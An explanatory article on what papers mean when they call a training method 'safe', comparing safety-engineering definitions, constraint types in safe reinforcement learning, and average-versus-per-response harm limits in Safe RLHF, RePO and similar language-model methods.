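# What technical papers mean when they call a training objective or method safe

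## What a claim that a training method is safe has to specify

Machine learning builds programs by adjusting them on data instead of writing out their rules. Researchers call this adjustment training, and many papers on new training methods describe the method as safe, conservative, stable or aligned. Each of these reassuring words covers several technical properties, some much weaker than others, so a reader who knows only the word cannot tell which property the researchers have established. "Safe" is especially awkward because engineers in other fields already use it for a property that no training method can have on its own.

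### How a chatbot learns from feedback

A pharmacy chain might want a chatbot to answer customers' questions about medicines. It starts with a language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters) that produces text piece by piece. Given a prompt, such as a question about the maximum dose of a painkiller, the model assigns a probability to every possible response. The chatbot draws one at random according to these probabilities, so two customers who type the same question can get different answers. The model is an example of a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action (here, a response) in each situation (here, a prompt).

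The pharmacy now fine-tunes the model, which means training an existing model further for a narrower job. Fine-tuning needs a training objective, the quantity that the training run is set up to increase or decrease. A simple objective is the probability that the model gives to a collection of good answers written by pharmacists. At each step, the computer calculates the gradient of the objective, which is the direction in parameter space that raises the objective fastest. A rule called the optimizer then turns the gradient into a small change to the parameters. A training run repeats this process many times.

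People find it easier to judge an answer than to write a good one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this. Reinforcement learning in general, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes it, trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time, and its result is a policy. In RLHF, the reward comes from people's judgments. In the usual recipe, as described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare pairs of responses, engineers train a reward model to predict which response people prefer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then tunes the chatbot to earn a high predicted reward. Another textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes explicit that this predicted reward is only a proxy for what people want. A penalty keeps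 the chatbot close to the model it started from, which limits how far the training can exploit the proxy's mistakes.

Some methods add a second number, the cost, which is higher for more harmful responses. In practice, a trained network called the cost model usually predicts it in place of a human judge. The pharmacy can then ask for the highest reward that keeps the cost under a limit. Since responses are random, the limit normally applies to the expected cost, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If a dangerous answer costs 1, any other answer costs 0, and the chatbot gives a dangerous answer one time in fifty, the expected cost is 0.02, even though each dangerous answer still has a cost of 1.

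### What safety engineers mean by "safe"

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means injury to people or damage to property or the environment. Tolerable risk is the level society accepts in a given context. The guide is still in use, and IEC (2026) has published a supplement to it. The National Academies adapt these definitions and add that safety is neither binary nor absolute. The tolerable risk for the same airplane differs between commercial and military service.

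*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the *use* of AI, and treats it as a property of the whole system. By this standard the pharmacy's training method is neither safe nor unsafe, because whether customers come to harm also depends on who asks the questions, whether a pharmacist checks the answers, and whether the box carries the right dose in large print. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about benchmark scores for "safety" or "alignment". It regards good scores as necessary but describes them as properties of a component, and accidents can happen when every component works to specification. One of its cases is the Boeing 737 MAX-8. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker, but the subsystem differed in the MAX-8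 in ways that nobody had communicated to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

A component can also do exactly what its designers intended and still cause harm. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of a self-driving car. A functional requirement states what the car must do, such as move into the correct lane for a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids it to cross the lane boundary if that would force other road users to brake, accelerate or corner sharply. Khlaaf criticizes AI researchers for conflating these two kinds of requirement, and with them safety and alignment (roughly, a system's fit with human intentions and values). She also wants developers to state the operating conditions they designed a system for, because nobody can work through its possible harms without them.

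AI researchers have not settled on the engineers' definition or on any other. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, find no clear consensus on what makes an AI system safe, and argue that the word has stretched to cover milder harms and new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find no agreement on which research belongs to the field either. Suppose a customer gets instructions for poisoning someone by lying to the pharmacy's chatbot. The International AI Safety Report, which *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) quotes and criticizes, defines safety as avoiding harmful outputs and counts use for nefarious purposes among them, so by its definition the chatbot has failed. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to unintended harm in settings without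 an adversary, so by its definition this looks like a security problem.

A paper can still prove something useful about a component. ISO/IEC advise standards writers to replace "safe" with the objective wherever possible, for example by calling a floor covering "slip resistant" instead of "safe". A manufacturer can test slip resistance without knowing the whole building. A claim about a training method can be as modest and testable as that if it specifies what the word "safe" leaves out.

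### Seven questions

1. Which quantity does the method bound? For the pharmacy it might be the score from a cost model, the probability of a refusal, or the number of answers that pharmacists flag. These can come apart: a cost model that has never seen a question about a new drug may score a lethal answer as harmless.

2. Compared with what? *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates absolute claims, that a system is acceptably safe for a purpose, from marginal ones, that it is at least as safe as an earlier version. If the old chatbot gave one customer in ten a dangerous dose, a new one that does the same satisfies the marginal claim.

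3. Over which cases? An average cost of 0.01 over 1,000 prompts can mean that every prompt carries a one-in-a-hundred risk. It can also mean that ten prompts produce a dangerous answer every time. A bound on the average permits both, and only a bound for each prompt separately would expose the ten.

4. With what probability, and over what randomness? *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sorts methods into those with soft constraints, which carry no formal guarantee, those with probabilistic guarantees and those with hard ones. "With 99% probability" is still incomplete. It may mean that 99 training runs in 100 produce an acceptable chatbot, or that an acceptable answer reaches 99 customers in 100.

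5. At what time? *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes methods whose every intermediate policy meets the constraint from methods that meet it only once training has converged. The difference matters a great deal for a robot that learns by moving around a room. It matters less for a chatbot that no customer can reach until training ends. Some theorems are weaker than either, because they describe only the perfect optimum of the objective, and real training runs stop short of it.

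6. Under which assumptions? *Learning to be Safe* (2020) contains a theorem that all new policies met during later training keep the probability of failure below a set level. The proof assumes an optimal "safety critic", a network that estimates the true probability of future failure for every situation and action it has experienced. It also assumes that the earlier training data cover everything the agent will meet later. A network good enough to satisfy the first assumption would already have solved much of the problem.

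7. On what evidence? A theorem may cover the algorithm that the researchers ran, or an idealized relative of it, or there may be no theorem and only experiments. Habli observes that freedom from unacceptable risk is rarely a certainty and that people can state it only with some degree of confidence, which rests on assumptions and acknowledged uncertainties. The reader needs to see those too.

### One sentence, three readings

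A paper might claim, "Our method guarantees safe fine-tuning." *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes how fine-tuning a language model even on harmless data, such as mathematics problems, can break its safety guardrails. Researchers have proposed many remedies, and the reference list of *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) includes Safe LoRA, Safe Delta and SafeGrad. Three recent papers illustrate how many different things the claim could mean.

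A safety claim could mean that few examples get worse. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) starts with risky prompts, each paired with a desired response, and measures how much fine-tuning lowers the probability of that response. The method limits the share of examples on which the drop exceeds a threshold. The main experiments used 5,000 examples, a threshold equivalent to losing about a tenth of the original probability, and a permitted share of 5%, so up to 250 examples could fall further than that. At each step, the algorithm corrects the fine-tuning direction just enough to respect the limit. The paper notes that the guarantee needs exact values of the constraint and its gradient, but the algorithm estimates both from small batches, so sampling noise can break the limit.

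A safety claim could instead mean that the expected cost stays low throughout training. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) proves such a bound for reinforcement learning in general. If the starting policy respects the cost limit, then with high probability every later policy exceeds the limit by at most a small margin. More trial runs per update shrink the part of the margin due to sampling, but not the part due to bias in the estimates. The probability is over the randomness in those trial runs, and the guarantee weakens with each update. If the bound has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing at each update, confidence falls to 99% after 1,000 updates. The paper tests the method on a humanoid robot and a small drone, and states that the version used in those tests does not meet all the theorem's assumptions.

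"Safe" could also mean that the model never prefers a forbidden action. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) starts from a complete labeling of actions as safe or unsafe in each situation of an old task. The method computes a box around the old parameters inside which every policy provably ranks a safe action first wherever an unsafe one exists, and it clips the parameters back into the box after each update. The guarantee has no exceptions, but it covers only the old task, and only an agent that always takes its top-ranked action. *SafeAdapt* demonstrates the method on small grid-world games. A complete labeling for a chatbot would have to cover every possible response to every risky prompt, which nobody could produce.

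| | Few examples get worse | Expected cost stays low | No forbidden first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Drop in the probability of the desired response | Expected cost of a whole interaction | Label of the top-ranked action |
| Compared with | The model before fine-tuning | A fixed limit | A fixed set of labels |
| Cases | All but a set share of the safety examples | The average over interactions | Every old-task situation with an unsafe option |
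| Probability | Certain, if the calculations are exact | High, over the trial runs used in training | Certain |
| Time | Every step | Every update | Every update and the returned model |
| Main assumptions | Exact constraint values and gradients, very small steps | Limited bias, small steps, a smooth constraint, a workable update each time | Complete labels; the agent always takes its top choice |
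| Evidence | Proofs for the idealized method; tests on three language models | Theorem; robot tests that do not meet all its assumptions | Computed certificate; tests on grid worlds |

The three meanings cannot be ranked from weakest to strongest, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the pharmacy tests chatbots on 100 risky prompts, each with only two possible responses, a refusal and a harmful answer. A harmful answer has a harm score of 1, and the average harm score may not exceed 0.05. The probability of refusal may fall by more than a tenth of its original value on at most five prompts.

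On every prompt, one chatbot gives the harmful answer 60% of the time, both before and after fine-tuning. It passes the test for regressions because nothing got worse, but its average cost is 0.6 and its top-ranked response is always the harmful one.

In another model, the probability of a harmful answer rose from 1% to 40% on each of the 100 prompts. Refusal is still the most probable response to every prompt, but a chatbot that samples its responses at random will answer these prompts harmfully about 40% of the time.

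A chatbot that also began at 1% might stay there on 94 prompts and jump to 55% on the other six. Its average is then about 4.2%, which is within the limit. But it has six regressions, one more than allowed, and it ranks the harmful answer first on those six prompts.

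## Guarantees on average, with high probability and in every case

The last chatbot in the pharmacy's test kept its average harm within the limit but still ranked a harmful answer first on six prompts. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning write limits on averages and on individual cases as formulas, usually within a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). We can use these formulas to work out which guarantees imply others, and how far a limit on the average restricts harm in individual cases.

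### Constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) describes an agent that acts in steps. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the probability of each starting state, a reward and a cost for each action in each state, and a constraint on the costs. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines the task as finding the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that satisfy the constraint. Safe reinforcement learning does not always refer to constraints. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) calls the term "heavily overloaded" and identifies three other meanings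 in the literature: consistent performance, an objective that matches what people want, and a way for humans to intervene.

For the pharmacy's chatbot, the state can be the conversation so far and the action the next reply. The customer's response then produces the next state. A whole conversation is a trajectory, or episode, and its total cost is

C = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

up to the last reply, where cₕ is the cost of the reply at step h. The discount factor γ makes later costs count less. With γ = 0.9, a dangerous reply at step 10 counts for about a third as much as the same reply at step 0. Take γ = 1, so that all replies count equally, except where another value appears.

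| Constraint | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | E[C] ≤ d | The average total cost is at most d |
| Chance constraint | P(C > d) ≤ δ | At most a share δ of trajectories cost more than d |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | CVaR(C; α) ≤ d | The worst share α of trajectories cost at most d on average |
| Almost-sure cumulative cost | P(C ≤ d) = 1 | A trajectory costs at most d with probability 1 |
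| Limit at every step | P(cₕ ≤ ξ) = 1 for every h | No single action costs more than ξ, with probability 1 |

CVaR is the minimum over z of z + E[max(C − z, 0)]/α. The minimizing z is the cost at which the worst share α of outcomes begins, and the second term adds the average amount by which those outcomes exceed z. Some papers use the percentage for the worst outcomes and others for the rest, so "CVaR at 95%" and "CVaR at 5%" can mean the same thing.

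A "limit at every step" can also apply only on average. The survey lists a version that bounds the expected cost at each step, E[cₕ] ≤ ξₕ, so an individual reply can far exceed the limit if costs at that step are low enough in other conversations.

Suppose the pharmacists assign a cost of 1 to a misleading reply, 10 to one that could put a customer in hospital, and 100 to one that could kill them. Three chatbots each give at most one bad reply per conversation and have the same average cost.

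| Bad replies | Average cost | Conversations that cost more than 1 | Average of the worst 5% | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading, in half of conversations | 0.5 | None | 1 | 1 |
| Hospital, in 1 of 20 | 0.5 | 5% | 10 | 10 |
| Lethal, in 1 of 200 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 10 | 100 |

All three chatbots satisfy a limit of 0.5 on the expected cost. A chance constraint that lets at most 1% of conversations have a cost above 1 rules out the hospital chatbot but allows the lethal one, because it limits how often the cost exceeds 1 but not by how much. CVaR at the worst 5% takes the size of the cost into account, but is the same for these two chatbots. Only an almost-sure limit of 10 rules out the lethal chatbot and allows the other two.

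### Which limits imply which

If every conversation has a cost of at most d, the worst 5% also average at most d. The average over all conversations cannot be higher than the average over the worst ones, so it is at most d too. An almost-sure limit therefore implies the CVaR limit with the same d, and the CVaR limit implies the limit on the expected cost. The CVaR limit also implies a chance constraint, because if a share α of conversations had costs above d, the worst share α would average more than d. These implications hold whether costs are positive or negative, but none of them holds in reverse, as the lethal chatbot with an average cost of 0.5 shows.

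A chance constraint alone does not bound the average cost, because the rare bad conversations could have arbitrarily high costs. If the cost cannexceed a known maximum M, then E[C] ≤ (1 − δ)d + δM. For example, if at most 1% of conversations have a cost above 1 and none can have a cost above 100, the average is at most 1.99.

A limit at every step also bounds the total. If each of twenty replies has a cost of at most 1, their total cost is at most 20. A limit on the total bounds each step only if costs are never negative, because a negative cost could offset a large one. The survey by Wachi and colleagues also describes an exact conversion from a limit on the total to a limit at every step. The agent starts with a budget of d and may never take an action whose cost exceeds the remaining budget. After each action, it subtracts the cost and divides what is left by γ. With a budget of 3 and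 no discounting, a reply with a cost of 2 leaves 1 for the rest of the conversation. Keeping to this changing limit is equivalent to keeping the total within d, so a per-step limit that can change over time covers both almost-sure constraints in the table.

A limit on the average cost can also limit the probability of unsafe behavior. Suppose the cost is 1 for each step in an unsafe state and 0 for every other step. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so if that number is at most 0.05, at least 95% of trajectories have no unsafe step. However, a low probability of unsafe steps does not guarantee a low expected number. If a robot spends ten steps in an unsafe state in 1% of trajectories and none in the rest, the expected number is 0.1, twice the limit, even though 99% of trajectories have no unsafe step.

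This link needs an undiscounted sum. With γ = 0.9, an unsafe step at step 20 adds 0.12 to the discounted cost. A policy that takes one unsafe step, at step 20, in 40% of trajectories therefore has an expected discounted cost of 0.049, which is within a limit of 0.05. The survey sets γ = 1 for this result. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) states the result for a constraint whose discount factor may be below 1, but its proof drops the discount. Repairing the result for a trajectory with last step H would require multiplying the limit by γ to the power H, which makes the limit about eight times stricter when γ = 0.9 and H = 20.

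### What an average does imply

Markov's inequality gives the most that anyone can conclude from an average alone. If costs are never negative and the expected cost is at most d, then for any positive t

P(C ≥ t) ≤ d/t.

Conversations with C ≥ t contribute at least t · P(C ≥ t) to the average E[C], and the rest contribute at least zero. So t · P(C ≥ t) is at most E[C], which is at most d.

With d = 0.5, at most 5% of conversations can reach a cost of 10 and at most 0.5% can reach 100. The hospital and lethal chatbots hit these bounds exactly, so nobody can tighten them without knowing more about the costs than their average. For t = 0.5 or less, the bound is 100% or more and rules nothing out. The average and almost-sure limits coincide when the limit is zero, because an expected cost of zero means that the cost is zero with probability 1, but practical limits are rarely zero.

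The same inequality applies to prompts. If the chatbot answers dangerously 1% of the time on average over 1,000 equally common prompts, then at most 20 of them can get dangerous answers at least half the time, but the inequality can't be used to find which ones.

None of this holds if costs can be negative, which does happen in practice. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) learn a cost from people's comparisons of trajectories and from labels that mark each trajectory as safe or unsafe. They train the cost model to score safe trajectories at zero or below and unsafe ones above zero, and the constraint requires the expected score to be at most zero. Suppose 40% of trajectories score +6 and 60% score −4. The average is zero, so the policy satisfies the constraint even though 40% of its trajectories are unsafe by the model's own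 scores. The average is also zero if 99% of trajectories are unsafe with a score of +1 and the other 1% score −99.

A known minimum score makes a bound possible again. If no trajectory can score below −b, adding b to every score makes them all nonnegative, and Markov's inequality gives P(C ≥ t) ≤ (d + b)/(t + b). For the policy with scores of +6 and −4, this bound is 4/10, which equals its share of unsafe trajectories. Anyone who reports an average limit on a learned cost should therefore also report the range of the scores.

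### The same gap in benchmark scores

A benchmark score is usually an average too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four, each built from one seed prompt, and the researchers kept a seed only if at least one of five existing models failed it at least once in four tries. Of the 18 models they then tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When the scoring required consistent success across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the lowest of them scored 80.5%.

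A tester can't calculate the stricter score from the single-try score. Suppose one model always fails on the same 3% of questions and never on the others, while a second has a 3% chance of failing on any question, independently each time. Both score 97% on a single try. If a tester asks each question four times, the first model gets all four answers right on 97% of questions and the second on about 89%. The second model scores worse on this test, but the first may be worse for the pharmacy, because customers who ask a question it fails on get a wrong answer every time.

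Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors in *Humanity's First Exam*, so the gap may be smaller for a chatbot that only reads text. Finding out would still require repeated questions.

### Two layers of probability

A robot that learns by trial and error does not know exactly how the world will respond to its actions. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) handles this by drawing many random candidates for the unknown dynamics, the rule that produces the next state. With enough draws, at least one candidate is close to the truth with high probability. Before each episode, the algorithm looks for the most rewarding policy whose expected cost in every candidate stays under the limit minus a margin for the remaining gap between the truth and the nearest candidate. With high probability, that policy's expected cost also stays under the limit in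 the real world.

Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy used during learning and the final policy have an expected total cost of at most d. The probability is over learning runs, since in some runs the random candidates might all miss the truth, or noise in the data might mislead the algorithm. The expected cost is an average over what can happen in one episode under a given policy. If δ is 0.005, each learning run has at least a 99% chance of meeting the guarantee.

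Individual episodes can still go badly in those 99 runs. If d is 0.5, every policy may have a 5% chance of an episode that costs 10, and a run of 1,000 episodes would then contain about 50 of them without contradicting the theorem. A smaller δ would not help, because it makes more runs good without changing what counts as a good run. Vignola and colleagues say in their conclusion that they use the classical constraint on expected accumulated cost and leave safety in each state to future work. Safe policy improvement promises that a new policy will not do worse than a baseline policy, and this guarantee, too, usually holds with high probability and concerns an expected return.

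The outer layer of this theorem is nonetheless strong for its kind, because the probability of 1 − 2δ covers all episodes together, whereas the guarantee of Mestres and colleagues holds with somewhat less confidence after each update.

The guaranteed property can itself be a probability. In *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, Belzner and Wirsing (2021) ask users to set the required probability that an episode is clean, meaning it contains no violation, and the required confidence that the policy reaches that probability. They run the trained policy repeatedly, count the episodes with and without violations, and update a probability distribution over the true rate of clean episodes. They treat all rates as equally plausible before testing, so a policy that has to be clean in 95% of episodes, with 99% confidence, needs 89 clean test episodes in a row. For a required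 rate of 99.9% at the same confidence, it needs 4,602.

More testing makes a user more confident about how often a policy fails, but it doesn't change the policy's true failure rate. A user can therefore become very sure that a policy fails in one episode out of twenty.

### Safe during training or safe at the end

The survey by Wachi and colleagues records whether each algorithm has a theoretical guarantee of safety during training, after convergence, at both times or at neither. The strictness of a constraint doesn't determine when it is guaranteed to hold. Sauté RL aims to keep total cost within a limit almost surely, but its guarantee begins only after convergence. DOPE uses a milder constraint, a limit on expected cost, and its guarantee covers both training and the period after convergence. The survey's table lists no theoretical safety guarantee for most of the other algorithms that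 limit expected cost and learn by acting in their environment.

Training can be unsafe because of the way algorithms usually enforce a cost limit. They subtract a penalty, λ times the cost, from the reward and adjust λ during training. While λ is too small, the policy gets a higher penalized reward by breaking the limit, and the algorithm raises λ only after costs have been high. Belzner and Wirsing note that this scheme ensures safety only when it converges to a solution, not while it learns.

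Safety during training can also be trivial. An offline algorithm learns from a fixed set of records and doesn't act until training is over, so the survey counts every such algorithm as safe during training. For three of the six offline algorithms it lists (COptiDICE, CPQ and CDT), this is the only safety guarantee in the table. By the same standard, fine-tuning the pharmacy's chatbot on a file of old answers is safe during training, even if the resulting chatbot is dangerous.

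The safe-exploration paper by Wachi and colleagues requires an agent that acts while it learns to keep the safety cost of every step within that step's limit, even in the first episode. Their algorithm, MASE, estimates the safety cost of each action with an error margin, and allows only actions whose estimate plus margin is within the limit. If no action qualifies, the agent uses an emergency stop that returns it to the start, and receives a penalty that teaches it to avoid the situation. The problem statement requires every step to stay within its limit with probability 1, but the theorem guarantees this only with probability 1 − δ, because the error margins may be wrong with probability δ. The theorem also assumes that the emergency stop always works. Without an emergency stop, the agent could reach a state where the limit is 0.1 and every available action has a safety cost of 0.5.

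Vignola and colleagues instead assume that prior knowledge already identifies at least one policy as safe. They argue that nobody can certify any policy without prior knowledge. In their hardware test, a remote-controlled race car had to drive around an obstacle, and the cost was the kinetic energy it lost in collisions. Starting with a model and a policy trained on earlier real-world drives, the car stayed within the limit while it improved, whereas a version that relied on the average cost estimate alone had higher costs. The published results average three training runs. The test is encouraging evidence for the method, but the theorem does not apply to the car, because the car used a group of neural networks in place of the Gaussian processes, a statistical model of unknown functions, that the theorem covers.

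### Why researchers still constrain averages

Averages are much easier to optimize than probabilities. If the reward and cost use the same discount factor, the expected value of the reward minus λ times the cost equals the expected reward minus λ times the expected cost, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can handle the combined score. A probability such as P(C > d) does not split up this way. The survey describes the corresponding constraint on unsafe states as very hard to solve directly, and researchers often replace it with a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. Stricter constraints also tend to lower the reward. A chatbot that refuses every question satisfies any limit on harmful answers but would be useless to a pharmacy.

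Averages are also easier to check than guarantees that hold in every case. If 2% of 10,000 test conversations contain a dangerous answer, the standard error of that figure is only about 0.14 percentage points. No number of tests can confirm that dangerous answers never occur. Even if none of the 10,000 conversations contained one, the true rate could be as high as 0.03% at the usual 95% confidence.

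Rare events with very high costs weaken this advantage. A test of 100 conversations has a 61% chance of missing all the lethal chatbot's bad replies and measuring an average cost of zero. Li and colleagues argue that such cost distributions are common because one violation leads to another. For example, a robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to be in danger again soon. They also find a problem with learning costs from comparisons, as Safe RLHF does for language models. A comparison shows which of two trajectories is worse, but not by how much, so a cost model can rank every pair correctly and still underestimate the average. They propose pushing the scores of unsafe trajectories further above the limit. They prove that this makes high scores more likely than the standard method does, but not that the resulting average is correct.

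The best argument for limiting an average is that some harms add up. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. Energy use adds up over a trip, so the total is the right quantity to limit. An average over many trips is still the wrong limit for the battery, because energy saved on other days doesn't help a driver who runs out of charge. An average limit would suit a delivery fleet owner who wants to limit the yearly electricity bill, since savings on one trip offset extra spending on another. By contrast, the safe-exploration paper by Wachi and colleagues describes Mars rovers, where a single violation may end the mission, so NASA's engineers want each rover to stay safe at least with high probability.

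## Safe training of language models: average harm and individual responses

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), the best-known method for training a language model under a safety constraint, limits the average harm score across responses. Scores can be negative, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones. Dai, Pan and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a limit on every response, but replaced it with a limit on the average because they found the stricter one too hard to enforce. Other researchers have since tried to restore some of the lost control over individual responses.

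### From people's judgments to a penalty

Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer follows the instruction better than a refusal, but the refusal is safer. Annotators who give only one overall preference have to weigh the two themselves, so Dai and colleagues collected separate judgments. Crowdworkers first labeled each response "safe" if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and "unsafe" otherwise. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

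The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R. It learns scores such that σ(R(a) − R(b)) predicts the probability that people prefer response a to response b, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model C in the same way, with higher scores for more harmful responses. Rankings only determine differences between scores, so they can't establish which score separates safe from unsafe. The safety labels do that. For a pair in which response w is more harmful than response l, the cost model minimizes

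−log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s_w · C(w)) − log σ(s_l · C(l)),

where s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The last two terms push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

Dai and colleagues describe their primary goal as the highest expected reward subject to

C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y.

They then explain that guaranteeing safety for all potential responses "is not straightforward using RL methods", and replace the constraint with

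E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where d is a safety margin that the user chooses. They introduce d to control the probability of harmful responses, but it directly controls only the average. It limits the probability only if the scores have a known minimum.

To enforce the limit, they combine PPO with the Lagrangian method, the usual scheme with an adjustable penalty weight λ:

minimize over the model, maximize over λ ≥ 0: −E[R] + λ(E[C] + d).

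λ falls whenever the recent average cost is below the limit, which weakens the pressure to remove the remaining harmful responses. Dai and colleagues consider this an advantage because it keeps the chatbot from sacrificing helpfulness for needless caution. They also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the changing λ did.

"Safe RLHF" trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot with seven billion parameters, in three rounds. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added these to the training data. Crowdworkers flagged 53.08% of the original model's responses as harmful and 2.45% of the final model's. This is good evidence that the method reduces harm, because people made the judgments. But both figures come from one set of prompts, drawn partly from the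 team's own attacks, and they don't show whether the remaining harmful responses cluster on a few prompts.

### Safety compensation

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "safety compensation" for the way a limit on average cost lets safe responses offset unsafe ones. In its example, a model's response to one prompt has a cost of −10 and its response to another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe.

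To test whether this happens in training, they picked prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. After training with Safe RLHF, about a third of the responses in each batch of 128 were still unsafe, compared with only a few after training with their own method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO).

The main experiment used the language models Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B. It also included SACPO, a method that trains for helpfulness and safety in separate stages. A response meets the limit if its cost is at most zero.

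| Model | Training | Mean cost | Responses within the limit | Safe responses according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Basic fine-tuning only | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
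| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

With Safe RLHF, Llama3.2-3B met the average limit with almost seven points to spare, yet nearly a quarter of its responses were over the limit. These are small, older models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. But a model of any size can meet an average limit while many of its individual responses exceed it.

The last two columns are not directly comparable. The cost model scored responses to test prompts from the dataset that had also supplied the training prompts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model used as an outside judge, scored responses to 100 prompts from that test set and 418 from other collections, including malicious instructions and requests for hate speech. Some of the drop from 90.58% to 51.16% may therefore come from harder prompts. The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B is the model Dai and colleagues published from the first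 of their three rounds, so its results don't contradict the 2.45% they reported for the third.

The same problem affects methods that enforce the average limit by other means. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) say in the abstract of *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* that their method, C-DPO, empirically "provides a safety guarantee". The version they recommend had a mean cost of −0.58 on test prompts, with a spread of 16.70. If the spread is a standard deviation and the costs follow a bell curve, about 49% of the responses were over the limit of zero. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) nevertheless credits C-DPO with "explicit safety guarantees".

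### Penalizing only the violations

RePO sets every negative cost to zero before averaging, so a very safe response cannot offset an unsafe one. In the example with costs of −10 and 5, the average violation is 2.5 and the penalty is 2.5λ. This improves on Safe RLHF's average because violations are never negative, so Markov's inequality limits how often large ones can occur.

Peng and colleagues go further and prove that the penalized problem is equivalent to requiring C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt in the dataset and every response the model could give. If any response with positive probability breaks the limit, the average violation is above zero and maximizing over λ makes the penalty infinite, so only a policy without violations avoids an infinite penalty.

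The proof needs a λ that can grow without bound, but the algorithm caps it at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama3.2-3B, to keep it from growing out of control. RePO also penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point π_ref, with weight β. For a fixed λ, the best policy under both penalties gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp((R(x, y) − λ · max(C(x, y), 0))/β).

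This weight is never zero for a response that the starting model could give. With β = 0.05, as in the experiments, and λ = 15, a cost of 0.1 shrinks a response's weight by a factor of about ten trillion, but a cost of 0.001 shrinks it by only a quarter. The cap therefore matters mostly for responses that the cost model scores just above zero. Some of these may be seriously harmful if the cost model is wrong.

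A standard language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so it cannot exactly satisfy the theorem's constraint if any prompt has even one unsafe response. The trained models also fell well short of the constraint, with 3.9% of Alpaca-7B's responses and 8.5% of Llama3.2-3B's over the limit. Peng and colleagues also make a more modest claim, that RePO improves safety "across nearly all prompts", which fits the evidence better than the theorem does.

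Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, reverse the order of the two operations. They average the costs first and penalize only the amount by which the average exceeds the limit d:

maximize E[R] − λ · max(E[C] − d, 0).

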